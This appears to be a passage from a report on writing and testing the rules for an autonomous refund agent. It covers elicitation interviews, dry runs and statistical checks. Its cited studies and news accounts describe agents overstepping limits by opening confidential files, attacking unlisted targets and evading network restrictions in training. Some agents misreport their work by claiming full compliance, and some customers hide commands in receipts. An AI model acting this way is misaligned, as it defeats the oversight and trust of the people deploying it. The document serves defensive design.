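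She also notices that the agent escalates only the third refund to one address in a week. Refunds for two coffee machines a week would total £19,760 a year without reaching a supervisor. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) studies cases like this, in which every step passes its check but the workflow breaks the policy. It argues that the right repair depends on where the protected quantity changes, and may be to move a check, add one, or give an existing one more information. Here the total for each card grows with every payment, so the check in front of the payment tool needs to use records from earlier months as well as the current week.

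The question also suits people's tendency to stop at the first example they find, since one bad case is enough. Siu and colleagues speculate that experience with breaking rules may be more useful for checking them than experience with writing them. If so, a detective or an auditor would be a better checker than another clerk.

### Running the agent without live effects

Until this point nobody has tested the agent itself. In a dry run, it receives copies of real requests while staff continue to handle the originals. Its payment tool logs each call and returns a realistic result, but moves no money. A clerk then judges what the agent would have done:

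| Did the agent follow the specification? | Was the result right? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No fault found |
| Yes | No | A wrong or missing rule |
| No | No | The agent, or the software that should have stopped it |
| No | Yes | The agent, and possibly the rule as well |

Without the first column, the elicitor might rewrite a good rule because the agent ignored it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long policy documents, found that agents often carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Others skipped the check and assumed it had succeeded. Some then wrote detailed reports claiming full compliance. The elicitor should therefore rely on the log of tool calls rather than the agent's account.

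An agent can also reach the correct result after skipping a required step. If it refunds a kettle without looking up the delivery date, the refund may be right today because most customers return things promptly. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined simulated retail tasks that had ended correctly and found that, in 47.6 per cent of the changes a plain agent made, it had skipped at least one look-up that the policy required. A system built to guide agents through the whole procedure reduced this to 34.7 per cent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) likewise found breaches of procedure in runs with perfect scores, including 11 cases where the agent did sums itself instead of using the required calculator.

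A dry run can't show how customers respond to the agent. The customers are talking to staff, so none of them argue with the agent's refusals or try a different story.

### Estimating how many rules are missing

Two independent interviews give a rough idea of how many rules remain undiscovered. Suppose one clerk supplies 30 rules and another supplies 24, of which 18 are the same. Together they have supplied 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. The first clerk had already mentioned 18 of the second clerk's 24 rules, or 75 per cent. If the second clerk's list is a fair sample of all the rules, the first clerk mentioned about 75 per cent of those too, and the total is

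30 ÷ 0.75 = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

About four rules are therefore missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate depends on what counts as the same rule. If the elicitor treats "no receipt" and "no order number" as different rules, the overlap falls to 17 and the estimate rises to 42.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 15 more rules that neither clerk would ever mention, because both have stopped noticing that they follow them. The clerks would still list 30 and 24 rules, with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 55, with 19 rules missing instead of four. The estimate is also too low if both clerks readily remember the rule about receipts and rarely think of the one about tags, because their lists then overlap more than independent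 samples would. Shared training and identical interview questions increase the overlap further. If the two clerks do different work, their lists could overlap less, which would make the estimate too high.

For clerks at the same desk, 40 is best treated as a minimum. A better check compares the interviews with a different kind of evidence, such as replayed cases. If the replayed cases reveal ten rules and only six are among the 36 from the interviews, the interviews found about 60 per cent of the rules, which suggests a total of 60.

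### What 150 clean cases prove

Suppose the agent then handles 150 new, randomly drawn requests in a dry run without a violation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^150. When *p* is 2 per cent, that probability is just under 5 per cent, so the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 2 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit.

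Finding no violations in 150 cases puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 2 per cent. At 2,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 40 violations daily. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the retailer would need about 3,000 cases without a violation. A single violation among the 150 would raise the limit to about 3.1 per cent. These limits hold only if the person checking notices every violation. If she notices three in four, the 2 per cent limit rises to about 2.7 per cent.

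The calculation also requires independent cases that represent the requests the agent will receive. Fifteen variations on each of ten old cases don't count as 150 independent cases. If someone changes a rule because of a failed case, the retailer needs to test the new rule on a fresh sample, or it will have the same problem as the builder models, which passed their own easy tests.

The result doesn't apply to situations that the sample couldn't contain. Requests from March don't show what happens in the week after Christmas, and past customers had no reason to learn which stories an agent accepts. Rare situations are also likely to be absent. If one return in a thousand has a reattached tag, there is an 86 per cent chance that 150 random cases include none. The boundary cases and the detective's search cover some of these gaps, but those cases can't go into the 150 because people chose them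 deliberately.

### Keeping the specification up to date

A specification that passed every test in March can be wrong by June. Arora and colleagues want it to include rules for versions, acceptance thresholds, repeated tests, a return to an earlier version, and the response to incidents. They list whether people actually update such documents after incidents as a question for research. For the refund agent, the plan could be:

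| Event | Records to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A refund goes to the wrong person | Refunds, and any action with the same condition | Past cases, with this one added |
| The order tool gains a "merge orders" function | A new record, and every limit that applies per order | The dismissal question and a dry run |
| The company changes the language model | None, unless a test fails | Cases at every tier boundary and escalation trigger, then a dry run |
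| The company extends returns to 60 days | Every record that cites the returns policy | Read-back and new boundary cases |
| The supervisors' hours change | Escalation rules and the limit on approval requests | Requests that arrive when nobody is on duty |

Each record needs a version number, and the log should show which version the agent used. If the 30-day rule turns out to be wrong, the retailer can then find every customer it affected and restore the previous version while the manager decides what to do.

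Whoever approves a change should see the cases whose outcome it alters. Vatsa and colleagues also showed participants two policies that looked different but allowed the same access. Only 44 per cent recognised that the new version added no access, and only 39 per cent that it removed none. With a computed summary of the difference, 95 and 93 per cent did. For the returns manager, a list such as "these 48 customers would now get their money" would serve the same purpose.

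Staff overrides in daily work show which rules to revisit, even without an incident. If staff keep reversing the agent's refusals of day-31 returns after bank holidays, the rule is probably missing an exception. The retailer should ask for a reason each time and count overrides separately for each rule, because a total for the whole agent would hide the pattern.

When an escalation is needless, the reviewer approves the request without changes. Suppose the trigger for gift receipts sends the supervisor 50 requests averaging £45, and she rejects one. Each review saves about 0.02 × £45 = £0.90 on average and costs £6. The manager should consider removing the trigger, but should first send the supervisor some deliberately wrong requests to check that she is still reading them.

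When a refund rule is too generous, nobody reviews the payments it allows and customers don't complain. To catch this, a clerk has to check a random sample each month of the refunds the agent paid on its own.

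## How well the methods carry over to autonomous agents

Reviewing a monthly sample of refunds can reveal rules the interviews missed, but only after the agent has acted without them. The number of missed rules depends partly on how well the interview methods suit an agent. Researchers developed most of these methods to teach people or to supply knowledge to programs that could do far less than an agent.

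### What the older methods assumed

In most earlier projects, the knowledge went to a human reader who could fill gaps with common sense. Interviews with trauma surgeons became courses for other surgeons. PUFF produced a diagnosis, which a doctor could question before treating anyone. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a more recent app that Militello's team built after interviewing primary-care clinicians about screening for bowel cancer. It shows a patient's earlier tests from the medical record on one screen. Ten clinicians who tried it on mock patients answered questions more accurately than with the record system alone, and finished 29 per cent faster. If the interviews had missed a condition that makes an anaesthetic risky, a doctor reading the screen could still have thought of it.

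People fill such gaps so easily that they rarely notice. A colleague of the programme manager who tested U-Define would have known that "one year" meant a nine-month academic year.

Planning programs can only combine actions that somebody has listed. If no flight controller describes opening an airlock, no plan will include it. Because the programs have no common sense, a missing precondition can still produce a bad plan, such as one that sends an astronaut out without a bag, but a controller can read the plan before anyone carries it out.

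### What is different about an agent

An agent can act immediately on an incomplete description and combine actions in ways that nobody considered. Suppose the refund agent may also give goodwill vouchers of up to £50. A customer returns a £240 chair, and a full refund would need approval, so the agent refunds £200 and adds a £40 voucher. Both actions are on its list and within their limits. A planning program could find the same combination, but somebody would normally see the plan before it was carried out.

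Agents that work through ordinary screens rather than a short list of tools are becoming easier to deploy. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications, so developers don't have to connect it to each program separately.

Agents are also fast, mainly because a company can run many copies at once. A single task can still take a while. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports roughly 40 minutes per task on one set of simulated computer work, down from 75 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But running many copies removes a safeguard that clerks wouldn't think to mention. A clerk who hears the same story about a stolen parcel three times in a morning becomes suspicious, but an agent that handles each conversation separately won't notice the repetition unless other software counts similar claims.

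Customers may also lie to the agent about approvals they have received, or hide commands in what they send, such as white text on a scanned receipt. The clerk can help with the lies if the elicitor asks, "What have people told you to get money they weren't owed?" She has never had to deal with hidden commands, so a security engineer must supply the rule for those.

Finally, an agent may change after staff have tested it. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that revises an agent's set-up for each new task, and guardrails are among the eight parts it can edit. A retailer using such software would have to keep its payment checks where the software can't change them.

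These differences matter most when a practitioner leaves something out. The same omission can be harmless for a new colleague and costly for an agent:

| What the clerk leaves out | A new colleague | A planning program | An agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original payment must have gone through | Sees an error and asks | Makes a plan that fails | Sees an error and may try another way |
| Someone must inspect the item first | Sees the inspection shelf and asks what it's for | Plans a refund without an inspection | May pay without an inspection |
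| Nobody may tell a neighbour what a customer bought | Wouldn't dream of it | Has no action for it | Can do it with the e-mail tool |
| Odd cases go to the supervisor | Feels uneasy and asks | Follows the plan | May carry on |

### Preconditions and effects

The methods for eliciting preconditions carry over best, because an error usually reveals a precondition the clerk forgot to mention. The closed questions designed for spacewalk planners therefore need little change.

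Methods for eliciting an action's effects carry over somewhat less well, because a missed side effect, such as a faulty kettle going back on the stock list, produces no error. The elicitor has to ask what people tidy up afterwards, since the agent won't tidy up unless somebody includes that step.

There is some direct evidence that interviews can improve an agent's work. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues interviewed two experts at Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each. One knew the company's simulation software, which engineers use to look for better designs of products such as car batteries. The other knew how to present data. The researchers wanted an agent that would draw useful charts for engineers with neither skill.

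The researchers turned clear if-then rules into program code. For example, an engineer should first check whether the search has converged, meaning that its results have settled, because an unfinished search gives unreliable answers. They put advice on presentation in the model's prompt, such as using solid lines for settled results and dashed lines for unsettled ones. Testing then revealed something an interview had missed. The agent's early charts were uninformative and had visual flaws, so the researchers collected more rules about the most common chart types.

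Twelve people rated charts from five scenarios on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, while a simpler system, a language model that could only look up manuals and code examples, averaged 0.85. In one scenario, the chart had to show whether a search had converged. The simpler system plotted 14 quantities on an axis so long that the chart was unreadable, and it scored 0.50. The agent followed the experts' rules and scored 2.75.

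The gap is large, but the study compared having expert knowledge with not having it. The agent also had extra components, including a program that sorted requests, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference. Ulan uulu and colleagues didn't test whether another way of questioning the same experts would have worked better. Their agent also only drew charts. Its rules described how to do that well, and the person who asked for a chart can see if it is bad. The study provides no evidence about rules on what an agent may do or when it should hand over.

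### Permission conditions

A permission condition carries over well to agents when it depends on a fact in a database. For example, once a clerk has explained when a 30-day limit starts, software can apply the limit to an agent as easily as to her. Getting her to mention the condition is the hard part, and it is equally hard whether a person or an agent will use her answer.

Conditions that depend on what the clerk can see transfer badly to an agent, which is why the refund record needed an inspection result after she mentioned the coat with the reattached tag. The elicitor can find other such conditions by asking, "What do you check at the counter that you couldn't check over the phone?"

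Other permissions are safe only because people are slow. Suppose clerks may reissue a lost voucher without checking whether the customer has used the original. They do it about twice a week, so the loss is small. But a customer who discovers that an agent will do the same at any hour can ask 50 times in a night from different accounts. The clerk described the practice accurately, but it was safe only at the old volume. The elicitor should therefore ask about each permission, "Would this still be all right a hundred times a day?"

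### The prohibitions nobody mentions

The methods arguably carry over worst for prohibitions. Most interview methods start from the work people do and the cases they remember. If no colleague has done something, it has caused no incident and nobody has had to refuse it, so there is no case to remember. In one study, surgeons left out about half of the actions in an operation they knew how to perform. They would be even less likely to list things that no surgeon would try.

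An agent might try actions that no clerk has ever taken. Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived and the courier says that it did. To settle the matter, the agent e-mails a neighbour who is also a customer, describes the order and asks whether he has seen it. This breaks none of the conditions in the refund record, because those concern the payment.

The argument doesn't apply to every prohibition. Some staff have refunded their own purchases or taken money from the till, so their colleagues know that these acts are forbidden. The store detective found a fraud of this kind within an hour. But practitioners can't recall misdeeds that are possible or tempting only for an agent.

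Another objection is that a language model already has common sense. It has been trained on many texts about privacy and may well avoid writing to the neighbour without being told. If so, the retailer would need to state only the rules specific to its own business. Researchers can test whether agents fill in missing rules.

### AM-Bench: what agents do when rules are unclear

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a folder, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the background information or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The constraints include permitted actions, access rules and approval requirements.

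They tested five models: two from DeepSeek, two GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and carries out its tool calls. They tried every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers judged each agent by the complete version's rules, regardless of what it had been told.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
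|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal mostly stopped the agents from finishing. When the constraints were unclear, the agents finished about as often but broke far more rules. When the constraints were missing, every run that completed the task broke at least one of them.

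An agent's finished work may not show what it did along the way. In a task to write a report on website traffic, one DeepSeek model produced identical reports in all twelve of its runs, across two harnesses and with complete or ambiguous constraints. In some of those runs it had opened confidential files, which a manager who checked only the reports would not have noticed.

The 4.7 per cent overstates how badly agents behave when nobody mentions a rule, because the instructions also encouraged them to break it. In the complete version of the scheduling task, the agent may not open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that it exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which would probably lead a conscientious new employee to open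 the packet too.

The ambiguous version is only slightly fairer. It forbids clearly secret material, while the tool's description presents the packet as necessary to complete the agent's submission. Agents still obeyed the unstated rules in fewer than half of these runs.

Huang and colleagues' results therefore support the narrower conclusion that agents don't reliably work out an employer's unwritten rule when a forbidden tool looks useful for the job. They don't show that agents lack common sense about outrageous acts such as writing to the neighbour. Many of a retailer's missing rules concern tools that look useful. For example, the function that corrects delivery dates looks useful to an agent trying to help a customer on day 31.

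### Forbidding whatever isn't listed

The usual remedy is to block actions by default, as Progent does, so that nobody has to foresee the e-mail to the neighbour. The retailer lets the agent e-mail standard texts to the address on the customer's account, and software blocks all other e-mails.

Banning every unlisted action by default works well for narrow tools, but it has three weaknesses. First, the £200 refund and the £40 voucher are both on the list, so the ban wouldn't stop the agent from giving a customer both. The retailer also needs a limit on the total a customer receives for one order. Second, an entry can be too broad. "Send an e-mail" permits almost anything if the agent writes the text itself. Third, if the agent uses ordinary screens, it is unclear what should count as a listed action. A list of permitted websites is a start, but a single order page may contain buttons for refunds,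 addresses and dates. The retailer could give the agent its own login that shows only the buttons it needs.

Software also has to enforce the default. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told GPT-6 Astra that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. The model still attacked unlisted simulated targets in some tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

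### Asking about harms as well as practice

The elicitor can also start from the damage and work back to the actions. Practitioners struggle to imagine everything an agent might do, but they often know what can go wrong for a customer. When asked "What could this desk do to somebody that we couldn't put right?", the clerk remembers a man whose wife had moved out to get away from him, and who rang to find out where her parcel had gone.

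The elicitor uses this to write a rule that the agent may give an address, or the contents of an order, only to the account holder. The rule covers the phone call, the e-mail to the neighbour and a copy of the delivery note sent to the wrong person. The clerk didn't have to imagine an agent doing any of these things. An engineer then checks which of the agent's tools could disclose an address.

Naming one harm can replace a long list of forbidden actions, so asking about harms is probably the best use of a practitioner's time once the ordinary questions are finished. But she mainly knows the harms she has had to deal with. She is unlikely to think of an agent that sends a courier 5,000 enquiries in an hour, or one that tries to reset the password on the courier's website. The retailer should ask its security staff and the courier the same question. The surgical studies counted forgotten steps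 and decisions, not forgotten harms, so they don't indicate how complete the answers would be.

### Escalation rules

Escalation triggers that software can calculate carry over to autonomous agents much better than a clerk's feeling that something is odd, because they don't depend on the agent noticing anything.

*AM-Bench* shows that agents seldom ask for clarification unprompted. They did so in 31.8 per cent of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9 per cent of runs with missing constraints. An agent can easily continue without a rule but has difficulty continuing without a goal, which probably explains much of the gap. The invitation to use restricted material may also have made questions seem unnecessary.

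Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by assuming that any agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When constraints were missing, it would have risen from zero to only 3.2 per cent, because so few agents asked.

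The harness made more difference than the model. On the incomplete tasks, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. A retailer that changes its harness should therefore repeat its escalation tests, even if it keeps the same model.

The other parts of an escalation rule are difficult for a different reason. A supervisor can describe how she handles two requests an hour from people she knows, but not how she would handle thirty from an agent. Militello recalls early criticism that cognitive task analysis interviews, which ask about past events, reveal only how people work now. To address this, she and her colleagues combined the interviews with models of the work and with methods for evaluating proposed designs. They call the combination Integrated Cognitive Analysis and intend it for teams in which people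 work with highly automated systems.

In a nine-month project, they used it to advise the US Army on how many people should fly its future helicopters, and with what automation. They concluded that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would still need a full crew, but that a smaller crew could probably handle predictable missions such as resupply. NASA later adapted the method to advise on crews for Mars missions. These projects show that practitioners can help to plan work that doesn't exist yet, but not that their recommendations are right, since the Army's study concerned future aircraft. The projects also dealt with crews and cockpit automation, not permissions for software.

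Militello says the method's main drawback is the amount of labour it takes. A retailer could use the basic idea with little labour by taking a supervisor through an imaginary Saturday after Christmas. The elicitor hands her printed requests at the rate the agent would send them and notes when she starts to skim, which ones she puts off and whom she wants to call. An afternoon of this would test the limit of three requests an hour better than asking her whether it sounds reasonable.

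### Rules that the agent was given and broke

Better interviews can supply missing rules, but they can't ensure that an agent follows the rules it already has. In *AM-Bench*, agents with complete instructions broke at least one constraint in 1.3 per cent of runs. At that rate, the refund agent would break a rule in 26 of its 2,000 daily requests. Refunds differ from the benchmark's tasks, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, but even a small rate justifies checks that work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

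In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, partly because the model exceeded its authorisation in testing. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The press accounts give no rates for these failures.

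Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved by giving up less often before finishing a task, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult. This matters to anyone who relies on software checks, because a persistent agent whose £240 refund is blocked may look for a voucher, a second order number or a different tool. The message reporting the block should therefore state that a person will decide and that the agent must not compensate the customer in any other way. The retailer should also log whatever the agent tries next.

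Retailers can't yet use published tests to decide which model to trust. OpenAI tested whether models with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's simulations. Eastern Eye reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

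AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that the models may have behaved differently if they realised they were in a simulation. Neither test resembles the work of a returns desk. But a model that scored zero on its developer's test went out of scope on AISI's, so the retailer has good reason to test with its own rules and tools.

AISI also found cases where it was unclear whether a rule was missing or had been broken. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The retailer could guard against such reasoning by naming the most serious prohibited actions individually in the prompt, as well as using software to block every action not listed as permitted. Naming them takes little effort, though these tests don't show whether it would help.

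Technical barriers can fail as well. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training. The model got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If the retailer's staff took as long to react, the £5,000 daily ceiling would limit the loss from unapproved refunds, provided the ceiling still worked.

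In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. It does not report whether the new model stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 did.

### Judging an interview by what the agent does

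The closest studies don't show which interview method leads to an agent that breaks fewer rules, which is what a company choosing between methods would most like to know. Cho and colleagues compared guidance from interviews with guidance inferred from past decisions, but they judged it by the quality of tutoring replies. AppSci-Bench linked what a model drew out of a user to how well the finished agent worked, but the user was simulated. The Siemens study used real experts but only one interview method.

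A retailer with 20 branches could run a more direct experiment. It randomly assigns ten branches to structured interviews about practice. In the other ten, the elicitor spends the same number of hours but uses half of them to ask about harms. Each branch's answers become a separate specification, and the same agent does a dry run of the same 1,000 past requests under each one. Some of the requests should contain tricks that fraudsters have used. Compliance staff then count the violations without knowing which method produced each specification.

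This would generate 20,000 results, but only 20 specifications. One unusually forthcoming clerk could make either method look good, so the retailer should compare the branches' totals instead of treating each request as independent evidence. For every violation, the staff would also have to record whether the specification contained the rule, because the interview didn't fail if the agent had the rule and ignored it.
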